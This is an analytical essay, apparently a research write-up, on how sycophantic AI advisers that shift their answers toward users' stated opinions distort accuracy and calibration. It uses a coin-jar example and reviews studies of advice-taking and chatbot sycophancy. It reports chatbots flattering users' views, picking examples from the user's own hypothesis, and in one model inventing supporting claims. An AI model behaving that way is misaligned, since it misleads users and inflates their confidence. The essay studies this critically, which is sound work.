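When the judge and adviser are equally accurate, s* is 100/200, or 0.5. With the better adviser, it is 25/125, or 0.2. At these values, the advice has typical errors of 7.1 and 4.5, the lowest possible in each case. The judge should then adopt the advice unchanged, because it already gives her estimate the best weight.

More generally, the weight that makes the judge's final estimate as accurate as possible is

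w = (1 − s*) / (1 − s)

If the adviser's adaptation rate is s*, the judge should adopt the advice as given. She should move only part of the way from her own estimate to the advice if the rate is lower, and past the advice if it is higher. With the better adviser and an adaptation rate of 0.5, the right weight on the advice is 1.6, so she should move 1.6 times the distance from her estimate to the advice, which hardly anyone would choose to do.

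An adviser can rarely know both variances. Bednarik and Schultze studied what happens when a judge misjudges the ratio between them, and the same mathematics applies to an adviser. If the better adviser overestimates the judge's accuracy relative to its own by a factor of three, it will move 0.43 of the way toward her estimate instead of 0.2. Its advice will then have a typical error of 5.2, slightly worse than the 5.0 it would have had if it had ignored her estimate. Adaptation makes the advice more accurate only if the rate is below 2s*, which here is 0.4.

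Moderate mistakes about relative ability are less serious. In Bednarik and Schultze's analysis, if one party's typical error is 50 percent larger than the other's, weighting by estimated ability is more accurate than simple averaging even when the estimate of the ability difference is off by 50 percent. Averaging is safer when the difference is small or hard to detect.

By this standard, some of the rates measured in language models look high. GPT-5.4 mini moved about 0.71 of the way toward users who condemned acts of defiance. On a factual question, that rate would be right only if the model's error variance were about two and a half times the user's. Moral ratings have no agreed true value, so nobody can say whether the rate was right for them.

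### Counting the same estimate twice

Advice at the rate s* helps only a judge who knows what it contains. Suppose a judge has learned that averaging is a good rule, so she takes the midpoint between her own estimate and advice that already combines her estimate with the adviser's in the best proportions. She then counts her own estimate twice, once directly and once as part of the advice. With the equally good adviser, her estimate gets a weight of 0.75 instead of the optimal 0.5, and her typical error is 7.9 instead of 7.1. With the better adviser, her estimate gets a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.2, and her typical error is 6.3 instead of 4.5.

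A judge who knows how accurate the advice is can still give it the wrong weight. If she and the adviser are equally able, she might learn from experience that the adapted advice has a typical error of 7.1, compared with 10 for her own estimates. If she assumes the errors are independent, she will give the advice a weight of two thirds and end with an error of 7.5, which is worse than adopting the advice outright. She will also be overconfident, because she will believe her error is only 5.8.

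This puts two reasonable aims for an adviser in conflict. To make its advice as accurate as possible, it should move toward the judge. To make her final estimate as accurate as possible, when she is known to always move 39 percent of the way toward the advice, it should exaggerate away from her, like the adviser in Liu and Sinchaisri's model. The equally good adviser would need a rate of −0.28, and the better one −1.05. But the exaggerated number is not the adviser's actual estimate, and a judge who adopted it as her own would be badly misled. Telling the judge how the adviser arrived at its number seems better than either approach, provided that she uses the information.

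With probabilities, double counting can push the judge too far. Suppose she started from even odds and now thinks a claim is 70 percent likely. She asks an adviser that has no evidence either way. Its private estimate is 50 percent, but it moves halfway toward hers and reports 60 percent. If she treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds of 7 to 3 by the adviser's odds of 3 to 2 and arrives at 78 percent, even though neither of them has learned anything new about the claim.

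*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar error involving examples instead of estimates. Suppose someone is trying to discover a rule for number sequences and suspects "each number is two more than the last", when the real rule is "any rising numbers". An AI that picks examples to match the suspicion might offer 10, 12, 14. The user updates as if the real rule had generated the example, and becomes more confident in the wrong rule. But the AI would have offered that example whichever rule was true, so it should not have changed the user's confidence. The user in this model has no bias toward confirming evidence and applies Bayes' rule correctly, so the error comes only from being mistaken about where the evidence came from.

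### Can the judge undo the adaptation?

A judge who knows the adaptation rate can recover the private estimate:

P = (A − sJ) / (1 − s)

If the judge's own estimate is 100, the advice is 80, and the adviser gave her estimate a weight of s = 0.5, then the adviser's estimate before adapting was (80 − 50) / 0.5 = 60. She can combine 60 with her own 100 as if the adviser had never adapted.

How well the correction works depends on how accurately the judge guesses s. If she assumes 0.5 and the adviser has not adapted at all, she will move twice as far as she should. If the two are equally accurate, a judge who meant to average their estimates would end up copying the adviser's, with a typical error of 10, the same as if she had used her own estimate alone. Small details in the advice also matter more when s is high. At s = 0.9, each coin between the judge's estimate and the advice represents ten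 coins between her estimate and the adviser's private one, so rounding the advice to the nearest ten could hide most of what the adviser knew. At s = 1, the advice is identical to her own estimate, so she cannot recover the adviser's private one.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) give a formal model in which users do correct for agreement. Each user leans up or down, and the AI adds a fixed tilt in that direction to what it has observed. A rational user knows the average tilt but not the exact one, so she subtracts the average from the AI's advice and combines the result with her own opinion.

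For instance, suppose one user starts at +10 and another at −10, and each subtracts the tilt they expect from the AI's advice, then gives the result a weight of 0.5. If the AI tilts its advice by 4 toward each user and both expect this, the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 10, as it would with no tilt. If both expect no tilt, it shrinks only to 14. In this model, sycophancy therefore distorts decisions to the extent that it exceeds what people expect. Unpredictable sycophancy also makes the advice noisier, so a rational user gives it less weight.

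A fixed tilt is easier to correct than a shift proportional to the distance between the adviser's own estimate and the user's, because the user can subtract the same amount each time. Users might learn either pattern if they often saw the advice they would have received without stating an opinion, but an ordinary chat does not show them that. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a harder and more realistic problem, in which an informed user knows that some replies may be sycophantic and has to infer how often while also working out the answer to her question.

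### When judge and adviser make the same mistakes

So far the private estimates have had independent errors, which is often unrealistic for people and language models. If c is the covariance of the two errors (their correlation times both standard deviations), the right adaptation rate becomes

s* = (var(P) − c) / (var(P) + var(J) − 2c)

The best weight for two equally accurate parties is still 0.5, whatever the correlation between their errors, but combining their estimates improves accuracy less. At a correlation of 0.5, a judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.39 has a typical error of 8.7 coins with unadapted advice and 9.2 with advice that has moved halfway to her own estimate. Adaptation therefore adds half a coin to her error, compared with a full coin when the errors were independent.

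The change matters more for the better adviser. At a correlation of 0.5, s* falls from 0.2 to 0. The judge's estimate then adds no useful information, and any movement toward her makes the advice worse. At higher correlations, s* is negative. A model that is more accurate than its users and tends to make the same mistakes may therefore have no good statistical reason to move toward them.

*Getting more wisdom from the crowd* reports that the best weights for combining forecasts favor people who are accurate and whose errors differ from everyone else's, though in practice these quantities have to be estimated. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites a 1978 result by Hogarth that less expert but independent judges can outperform better ones whose errors are correlated. For example, a judge with a typical error of 10 who averages her estimate with that of an equally good, independent adviser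 reduces her error to 7.1. If the adviser's typical error is 8 but the adviser's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with hers, averaging reduces her error only to 7.8. Adapting to the judge can make an independent adviser more like the second one, more accurate alone but with errors correlated with hers.

The best evidence on whether experts allow for such overlap comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. The AI had not seen the radiologists' estimates, but it used the same X-rays, and the researchers told the radiologists so. Judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions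 did not improve their average performance.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final log odds are a weighted sum of her own log odds and the evidence from the AI. A perfect Bayesian would give both a weight of 1 and count only what the AI adds to her own reading. The radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26, and the model fitted best under the assumption that they ignored the overlap between the two.

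For example, suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist looks at a patient's X-ray and puts the chance of the condition at 30 percent, and the AI puts it at 40. Compared with the base rate, the AI's number looks like strong evidence for the condition. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves up to about 43 percent, higher than either number, even though both may have reacted to the same shadow on the X-ray.

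In 22.5 percent of the assessments, ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. Underweighting the AI could not have caused this by itself, because a person who only underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction. If professionals overlook an overlap that they know about, ordinary users probably do not correct for one that an AI creates by reading their own estimate. The experiment did not test this, however, and it involved a different kind of overlap.

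### Biased judges

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) divide an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias, and point out that averaging reduces the random error. An unbiased adviser can also reduce the judge's bias, but adaptation weakens this benefit. If the judge tends to guess 10 coins too high, her final estimate keeps 1 − w(1 − s) of that bias. When she gives advice a weight of 0.39 (w), she remains 6.1 coins too high on average after independent advice (s = 0), and 8.1 too high after advice that has moved halfway toward her estimate (s = 0.5). If the adviser has the same random error as the judge but no bias, her typical total error is 14.1 coins alone, 9.5 with independent advice and 11.6 with adapted advice.

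The right adaptation rate depends on whether the adviser can correct for the judge's bias. If it can, it can subtract 10 from her estimate and then move halfway, as before. If it can't, it should replace her variance of 100 in the formula with her average squared error of 200, which lowers s* to one third. An adviser that measures only how consistent its users are will leave out the bias and move too far.

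Bias that both parties share is harder to remove. If judge and adviser both tend to guess 10 coins too high, every weighted average of their estimates will too, whatever the values of w and s. Consulting more people who share the bias wouldn't help either. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, notes that shared information can bias the average of even a large and skilled crowd, and studies corrections that move the answer away from that average. Soll and Larrick's model of advice-taking, which Bednarik and Schultze summarize, implies that a shared bias strengthens the case for picking the more accurate party over averaging. Picking is harder when the adviser has already moved toward the judge, because she can no longer choose its private estimate.

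## Why does advice close to one's own opinion raise confidence?

When two people work separately and reach the same answer, their agreement is evidence that both are right. Suppose a judge and her adviser each get 60 percent of four-option questions right, and the adviser's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. Both give the right answer 36 percent of the time, and both give the same wrong answer about 5 percent of the time. So when they agree, they are right 87 percent of the time, and the judge should become much more confident.

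Now suppose the adviser sees her answer first and repeats it half the time. The two now agree on 71 percent of questions, up from 41 percent, but the answers they share are right only 68 percent of the time. A judge who doesn't know about the copying will be 87 percent sure of those answers, so her calibration gets worse even if she never changes an answer.

An adaptive adviser can therefore cause a second kind of harm, besides the loss of accuracy. The size of this harm depends on how people react when advice agrees with them partly because it was based on their own estimate. Psychologists studied this reaction with human advisers well before chatbots existed.

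### Advisers chosen because they agree

The closest human precedent is *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009). Participants estimated the calories in measured amounts of food, such as a cup of yogurt, and stated how confident they were. They then saw estimates from three earlier participants, could revise their own, and stated their confidence again. They earned a bonus for accuracy and could bet on their final estimates.

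On half the trials, the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they were the ones closest to the number the participant had just given. According to the extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, the researchers disclosed this in a heading on the screen, which described these estimates as "selected from those closest to your own initial opinion".

Participants became more confident after seeing the chosen estimates but not after seeing the random ones. They also bet more often after the chosen estimates (58 percent to 42 percent), although their final estimates were less accurate.

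Suppose a bowl of rice has 200 calories and a participant guesses 300. Three estimates drawn at random from a pool of 100 might be 150, 210 and 270, which would pull her toward the truth. The three closest to hers might be 290, 300 and 310. If she had guessed 120, the three closest would have been near 120. Almost any guess has three close neighbors in a pool that size, so finding them is very weak evidence that the guess is right.

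Each of these nearby estimates was still an honest one, made by someone who had never seen the judge's. An adaptive adviser instead changes its estimate to bring it closer to hers. The result for the judge is much the same, because in both cases the advice is close to her estimate as a result of what she estimated.

Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to whether opinions are consistent and neglect how they were collected. People therefore undervalue independent opinions, which often conflict, and put some trust in a consensus produced by selection. The heading and the estimates changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But a heading disclosing the selection is a reason for less confidence, so it probably does not explain the rise. The result also suggests that a general warning that a chatbot tends to agree with its users may have little effect,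 since these participants were told on every trial exactly how the agreement had come about and still became more confident.

People seem to see the value of independent advice, even if they do not always give it more weight. In *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*, Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) reported six studies comparing advisers who tended to make the same mistakes as one another with advisers who did not. When participants could choose, they preferred advisers who shared mistakes only if this did not reduce their accuracy. But when they saw both kinds of advice in turn, they generally gave more weight to the advisers who shared mistakes, even when those advisers were less accurate. This was mainly because these advisers agreed with one another more.

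### Agreement among advisers or agreement with the judge?

In the calorie experiment, the chosen estimates were closer to the participant's own and also closer to one another. If the participants' confidence came from seeing three people agree with one another, we could infer little about chatbots from the experiment, because someone who consults a chatbot usually has only one adviser.

Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, separated the two effects by adding a third kind of trial, in which the advisers agreed with one another but gave advice far from the participant's first estimate. In the rice example, the participant who guessed 300 might see 190, 200 and 210. Confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the first estimate. If it had depended mainly on agreement among advisers, 190, 200 and 210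 should have raised it about as much as 290, 300 and 310.

Psychologists call it social validation when people become more confident because someone else's opinion is close to their own. One adviser is enough to produce this effect.

The result for accuracy is less clear. The paper's abstract attributes "accuracy gains" to the advisers' interdependence. Read literally, this means that interdependent advice helped more, but the abstract also presents the finding as support for Yaniv and colleagues, who found the opposite. *Do we prefer consensual advice* (Wanzel, 2019), the thesis that contains the experiment, describes interdependent opinions as less accurate in earlier research. The abstract most likely means that interdependence explains the difference in accuracy between the kinds of advice, and closeness explains most of the difference in confidence.

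*A consistency account of advice taking* (2020) proposes that agreement among advisers and closeness to the judge's own opinion raise her confidence for the same reason. Each reduces the spread of all the opinions she is considering, including her own. With a single adviser, the spread depends only on the advice distance, the gap between her initial estimate and the advice.

### Advice made from the judge's own guess

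Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, varied the advice distance in small steps and gave one piece of advice at a time. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated the distances between EU capitals. The researchers told them their adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people in an earlier study, but a computer actually produced the advice by raising or lowering the student's own estimate by between 5 and 75 percent. A student who guessed 1,000 kilometers might see 1,050 on one trial and 1,750 on another.

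The other experiments used calories or the dates of events in German history, added an adviser with a poor rank, and extended the distances up to 150 percent. The main pattern appeared in all six experiments, which had 344 participants in total.

When the advice was very close, participants usually kept their own estimate. In the first experiment, they gave the nearest advice a weight of zero in about 80 percent of cases. This became much less common as the distance grew to about 20 percent, and hardly changed beyond that. Schultze and colleagues suggest that each judge sees no need to adjust when the advice falls within a range she treats as practically the same as her own estimate.

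The advice that participants most often left unused was also the advice that raised their confidence most. In the fitted curves, advice 5 percent away from a participant's own estimate raised confidence by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when participants estimated distances between capitals, and by about 1.3 points when they estimated calories. In the first experiment, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero once the advice was more than 35 to 40 percent away. A researcher who recorded only the weight of advice would have concluded that participants ignored the nearest advice.

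These numbers contained no information about the distance between any two cities. According to Schultze and colleagues, greater confidence after near advice makes sense only if judge and adviser reach their estimates independently and neither has much bias. The researchers had told the students that their adviser was independent, so the students had good reason to believe it. Someone who does not know that a chatbot has adapted to her estimate may just as reasonably make the same mistake.

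An adviser's reputation also seems to affect confidence. In the third experiment, participants gained more confidence from an adviser ranked 7th than from one ranked 78th. In the fourth, the low-ranked adviser raised confidence only slightly, however close the advice was to the participant's own opinion. If the same holds for AI, close agreement should reassure users most when they think highly of the system.

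However, looking trustworthy may matter less than being competent. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, average confidence was 62.6 with a trustworthy-looking adviser and 62.9 with an untrustworthy-looking one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Average confidence was 70 when participants' decisions matched the advice and 55.6 when they did not. Some of that gap may arise because people are both more confident and more likely to agree on easy questions. Schultze and colleagues avoided this problem by having the computer set how far the advice was from the participant's own opinion.

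*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* summarizes other recent experiments that also found that the gain in confidence shrinks steadily as advice gets further from a person's own opinion. In the paper's own data, people who were less certain of their first risk estimate revised it more. Advice that reassures someone could therefore make them less willing to use other advice.

A careful judge might instead become less confident after close advice. *Seeking advice* treats distant advice as a sign that the adviser is independent, since an opinion unlike one's own is less likely to have the same origin. But it also predicts that people will ask for more opinions after distant advice than after close advice. If so, an adviser that moves toward the judge's opinion makes her less likely to look for the independent opinion that could correct her.

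### Does closer advice persuade more?

A reasonable defense of adaptation is that people may dismiss advice too far from their own view, so an adviser that moves partway toward them could have more influence. Social judgment theory, which Sherif and Hovland set out in 1961, similarly predicts that moderately different messages change people's attitudes more than very similar or very different ones, and several studies of attitude change in the 1960s found that pattern. In experiments Yaniv published in 2004, people also gave the most weight to advice in the nearest of three bands of distance from their own opinion.

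But a somewhat higher weight on near advice is not enough to make the defense work, since the weight would have to double to offset an adaptation rate of 0.5. Schultze and colleagues found no increase close to that size. In all six experiments, bringing the advice closer made people move less toward it in total, over the range of distances tested.

Their combined data let us estimate how much less. In their fitted curve, the weight rises steeply at first, peaks when the advice is about 64 percent away from the judge's estimate, then slowly declines. In the coin-jar example, the adviser's private estimate of 60 is 40 percent away from the judge's 100. At that distance, the weight is about 0.30, so she ends at about 88. If the adviser moves halfway toward her and says 80, the advice is 20 percent away, the weight falls to about 0.26, and she ends at about 95.

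The defense is stronger when the adviser's private estimate is very far from the judge's. Suppose the adviser privately thinks there are 220 coins. By the same curve, advice of 220 gets a weight of about 0.28 and moves the judge up by 34 coins. Adapted advice of 160 gets slightly more weight, about 0.31, but moves her up by only 18. This small advantage in weight is uncertain, because the decline in weight at long distances was not statistically significant in the combined data.

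Schultze and colleagues think earlier researchers missed the low weight people give to near advice because they sorted distances into a few broad bands. Their fifth experiment followed Yaniv's method closely, with historical dates, similar payments and a different adviser each time, but varied the distance in small steps. Participants again gave more weight to moderately distant advice than to near advice.

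The defense could still hold in cases these experiments did not cover. Participants had no strong feelings about the distance between Lisbon and Vienna, and people may be more resistant to advice far from their own opinion when it concerns politics or health. The advisers also gave no reasons. A chatbot can explain why its estimate differs from the user's, which may make the estimate easier to accept without moving it closer. Because a computer made up the advice, the experiments measured only how far people moved, so we can't tell whether moving less made anyone less accurate.

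### How good advice worsens overconfidence

The weight of advice compares only best guesses, so it misses most of what happens when a judge hears an opinion close to her own. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) measure the influence of advice by how the probabilities that a person assigns to all the possible answers change after advice. This measure captures changes in confidence as well as in the best guess.

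For example, suppose a judge's best guess is 100 coins, and she thinks there is a 38 percent chance that the true number is within five coins of it. Her adviser also says 100. She keeps her guess but now puts the chance at 52 percent. The advice has changed what she believes, but the weight of advice doesn't measure this change. It is undefined here, and it would have been 0 if the adviser had said 101 and she had still kept her guess.

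That change would be right if both people's errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 10 coins. When two such estimates coincide, the typical error of the shared number is 7.1 coins instead of 10, which implies a 52 percent chance. Some of the reassurance people get from agreement is therefore reasonable, and a judge can use advice well without changing her answer.

Soll and colleagues found that when a high-quality adviser largely agreed with a person, the person's best guess and its accuracy changed little, but confidence rose significantly. Most people are already overconfident, so this can worsen their calibration. The experiments varied the adviser's quality and how closely the advice agreed with the person's first opinion. Depending on the combination, advice improved or reduced accuracy, and reduced or increased overconfidence.

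This can happen even with a good adviser that does not adapt, but adaptation makes close agreement more frequent. If the judge and adviser each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 coins, the adviser's own estimate falls within three coins of the judge's in 17 percent of cases. If the adviser shifts its advice halfway toward her estimate, the share rises to 33 percent. She therefore gets the most reassuring kind of advice about twice as often, although neither she nor the adviser knows more about the jar.

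### A 90 percent interval that is right half the time

The jar example also shows how far this could damage calibration. Suppose again that the judge and adviser are unbiased and make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 coins. The adviser moves halfway toward the judge's estimate (s = 0.5), and the judge averages her estimate with the advice. Averaging is plausible, and the title of one study, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, reports that people do this with machines.

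After each answer, the judge also gives a 90 percent interval, a range she expects to contain the true number nine times out of ten. She has never learned how accurate she or the adviser is, but she notices how far apart their estimates usually are and takes a small gap as a sign that both are accurate.

Her final estimate is F = 0.75J + 0.25P, as in the earlier case of double counting, and its actual error is typically 7.9 coins.

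She judges how large the errors are from the gap between the two estimates. If two independent estimates each have a typical error of σ, the typical gap between them is √2 × σ. The gap between her estimate and the adviser's private one is typically 14.1 coins, from which she would correctly infer that σ is 10. But she sees only half of that gap, 7.1 coins, and concludes that σ = 7.1/√2 = 5. She knows that averaging two independent estimates divides the typical error by √2, so she expects her final estimate to be off by 5/√2, or about 3.5 coins.

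For normally distributed errors, a 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so hers is F ± 5.8 coins. Her actual standard deviation is 7.9 coins, so the interval extends only 5.8/7.9 = 0.74 standard deviations to each side. It therefore contains the true value about 54 percent of the time, although she is 90 percent sure that it does.

The same steps work for any adaptation rate. The interval reaches

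1.645 × (1 − s) / √(1 + s²)

actual standard deviations to each side, which gives these results:

| Adaptation rate s | Typical gap she sees | Error she expects | Her actual error | How often her 90% interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 20% |

Calibration worsens well before accuracy does. At a rate of 0.2, her typical error is barely larger than without adaptation, but her interval misses the truth twice as often as she thinks. A study that measured only accuracy could easily miss the effect of a mildly adaptive adviser.

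Most of her overconfidence comes from judging the size of their errors by the gap between her estimate and the advice. If she knew that their private errors were typically 10 coins, but still assumed that the advice was independent, she would state an interval of ±11.6 coins. At s = 0.5, that interval would contain the truth 86 percent of the time, so counting her own estimate twice accounts for only 4 points of the 36-point shortfall in her interval's accuracy. If she assumed a typical error of 7.5 coins, halfway between the true value and the one the gap suggests, her interval would contain the truth about 73 percent of the time.

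The 54 percent figure was calculated for a hypothetical judge, and no experiment has measured it. The confidence ratings that Schultze and colleagues collected support the direction of the effect, but ratings on a seven-point scale can't be converted into interval widths. Real judges also have some idea of their own ability, especially on familiar tasks. Someone who regularly counted the coins afterward would soon notice that her intervals were too narrow, but people can't check the answers to many of the questions they bring to an adviser so quickly.

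## What happens when judge and adviser respond to each other over many rounds?

People often ask a chatbot about the same question several times in one conversation and revise their own view along the way. Their final view depends partly on whether the adviser returns to its private estimate before each answer or continues from its last answer.

In the coin-jar example, suppose the judge starts at J = 100 and the adviser at P = 60. The weight of advice is w = 0.39 and the adaptation rate is s = 0.5. The judge's final estimate in each round, F, becomes her J in the next.

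An adviser that returns to 60 each time first says 80, and the judge moves to 92.2. It then mixes 60 with 92.2 and says 76.1, and she moves to 85.9. Every round closes 19.5 percent of the gap between her estimate and 60, because that is the effective weight, w(1 − s). After n rounds, the share of the gap that remains is

[1 − w(1 − s)]ⁿ

After five rounds, 34 percent of the gap remains and the judge's estimate is 73.5. If the adviser had simply repeated 60, only 8 percent would remain and her estimate would be 63.4. Either way, her estimate will converge on 60 if she keeps asking, so this kind of adaptation only slows the adviser's influence.

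The outcome changes if the adviser overwrites its own view. Say that judge and adviser both update at the same moment, each moving toward the other's latest number. After one round she is at 84.4 and the adviser is at 80. The gap shrinks to 11 percent of its size each time (1 − w − s), and they settle at

(sJ + wP) / (s + w) = (50 + 23.4) / 0.89 = 82.5

They meet nearer to her guess because the adviser adjusts more readily than she does. But a chatbot reads the user's message before it answers, so a more realistic version has the adviser adjust first in each round. In that version, they settle at 88.8.

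Both adviser types come from an older literature on how opinions spread through groups. In DeGroot's model of 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of other people's and their own, as the overwriting adviser does. Friedkin and Johnsen added a pull back toward each person's initial opinion in 1990, which describes the adviser that keeps returning to 60. The judge might do the same and keep returning to her first guess of 100. With the same w and s, the possible endings are:

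| Who keeps returning to a first estimate | Judge ends at | Advice ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser only | 60 | 60 |
| Neither (both update at once) | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Neither (adviser moves first) | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Both | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Judge only | 100 | 100 |

According to Friedkin and Bullo, cited in *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Johnsen's model is the only one of its kind with a consistent series of tests on people. Language models may follow similar rules, at least with each other. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that in simulated dialogues, most models' opinions changed largely as the two theories predict. The predictions fit DeepSeek V3 closely and Mistral Large worst.

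*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that averaging keeps every opinion in both models within the range of the starting opinions. The judge in the jar example can't end above 100 or below 60, however long the conversation lasts. So these models can explain why a judge fails to learn, but not how someone becomes more extreme or more certain than either party was at the start. Explaining that requires a model in which the judge counts each reply as further evidence.

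### Hearing the same opinion five times

If the judge asks five times and hears 60 each time, she has still heard only one private estimate. If she treats the answers as five separate opinions, she will average them with her own estimate of 100 and arrive at 66.7. When the two parties are equally able and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 coins, her typical error is then 8.5 coins, compared with 7.1 if she had counted the adviser once. She will also be far too confident, because she will expect a typical error of only 4.1 coins, which is what six independent estimates would give.

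Most people would notice an adviser repeating itself word for word. The adaptive adviser instead gives 80, 76, 73, 70 and 68, which looks like reconsideration, but each number comes from the same 60 and what the judge has just said.

Adaptation can improve her accuracy. If she moves 39 percent of the way toward an unadapted adviser's estimate in each of five rounds, she ends up giving that estimate nearly all the weight, and her typical error is 9.2 coins. If the adviser adapts with s = 0.5, she moves more slowly, and her typical error after five rounds is 7.4 coins. The improvement is luck, because she happens to stop near the best mixture. She should keep her estimate when the adviser repeats the same opinion, unless the adviser adds a new fact or a reason she hadn't considered.

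### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Chatbots mostly give people examples and arguments, which look much more like new evidence than bare numbers do. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths prove that if a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, a user who follows Bayes' rule makes no progress toward the truth on average.

For example, a user is trying to work out a rule for number sequences. She gives a 70 percent chance to "even numbers that rise by two" and 30 percent to "any even numbers". Sequences from the narrow rule always rise by two, and we assume that a fifth of those from the broad rule do too.

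She tells the chatbot the narrow rule with 70 percent probability and the broad one with 30 percent, matching her belief in each, and the chatbot makes up a sequence that fits. If she names the narrow rule, the sequence rises by two. If she names the broad one, it does so a fifth of the time. She therefore has a 76 percent chance of seeing a sequence that rises by two, after which Bayes' rule raises her belief in the narrow rule from 70 to 92 percent. The other 24 percent of the time, the sequence refutes the narrow rule and her belief in it falls to zero. Her average belief afterward is 0.76 × 92 + 0.24 × 0, or 70 percent, the same as before.

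That calculation does not use the true rule. If the broad rule is correct, a chatbot that drew examples from it would refute her favorite rule on the first try 80 percent of the time. The sycophantic chatbot does so 24 percent of the time, and only because she sometimes names the correct rule herself.

The general proof works the same way. Write p(h) for the user's belief in a hypothesis and p(d) for the probability she gives to seeing some example d. Bayes' rule changes her belief to p(d | h)p(h) / p(d). Because the chatbot draws on her own beliefs, it also shows her each example with probability p(d). Averaging over the examples gives

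Σ p(d) × [p(d | h)p(h) / p(d)] = Σ p(d | h)p(h) = p(h)

The two p(d) terms cancel, and the remaining probabilities p(d | h) add up to 1. The update is circular because she is learning about her own hypothesis from data that someone generated by assuming it.

Individuals' beliefs can change a lot even when the average change is zero. A user who keeps getting examples of one hypothesis becomes steadily surer of it, whether or not it is true. The zero average also depends on people naming hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If the user in the example always named her favorite, she would see a rising-by-two sequence every time, and her confidence would rise to 92 percent.

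Batista and Griffiths then tested 557 people on a version of this task, with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. They did the same after each of two further sequences from the chatbot. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, which differed in their instructions.

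| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to be agreeable | 11.8% | not stated |
| Told to confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot, which had no special instructions about sequences, had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Their confidence fell sharply, which was mostly appropriate, since about 70 percent of them still had the wrong rule.

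The large gap between random and default comes from an exploratory comparison that the researchers had not preregistered. The preregistered comparison between confirming and contradicting chatbots showed a clear difference in confidence, but the difference in discovery (8.4 against 14.1 percent) could easily be due to chance. Random sequences may be better clues than sequences designed to contradict one guess.

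Dropout was also uneven. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1 percent of the random group and 1.8 percent of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If the people who left were the most confused, the random group's discovery rate is too high. Even if a sixth of that group left without naming a rule and none of them would have found it, the rate would still be about 25 percent, four times the rate among people who used the default chatbot. The confidence figures are harder to correct because nobody knows how confident the missing people were.

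The experiment is short for a test of a long-run theory, because each person saw only two sequences from the chatbot. The chatbot's examples were all true, but it misled people by leaving out the sequences that would have surprised them.

### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* explores a similar idea over a hundred rounds. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user can become certain of something false without reasoning badly.

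The user is deciding between a true claim and a false one, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. She starts at 50 percent. In each round she voices one of the two claims, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two new pieces of information, each with a 60 percent chance of favoring the truth. When it replies impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the claim she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly but believes every reply is impartial.

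Each reply then multiplies or divides her odds on the false claim by 1.5. She will be 99 percent sure of the claim once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 rates of sycophancy, from 0 to 100 percent.

Users almost never spiraled into believing the false claim when the chatbot was impartial. When it was always sycophantic, half of them did, and the other half became just as sure of the true claim, depending on which opinion they had voiced first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10 percent of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

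The risk in a conversation with no time limit, calculated directly from the model, is 0.8 percent with an impartial chatbot, about 3 percent if a tenth of replies are sycophantic, and about 31 percent if half are. The risks within 100 rounds are somewhat lower.

The loop between user and chatbot adds to the risk from false information alone. A doubt makes the user more likely to voice the false opinion, which brings another reply in its favor. By contrast, a chatbot that makes up random claims in half of its replies, whatever the user thinks, would mislead at most 9 percent of users in the same way.

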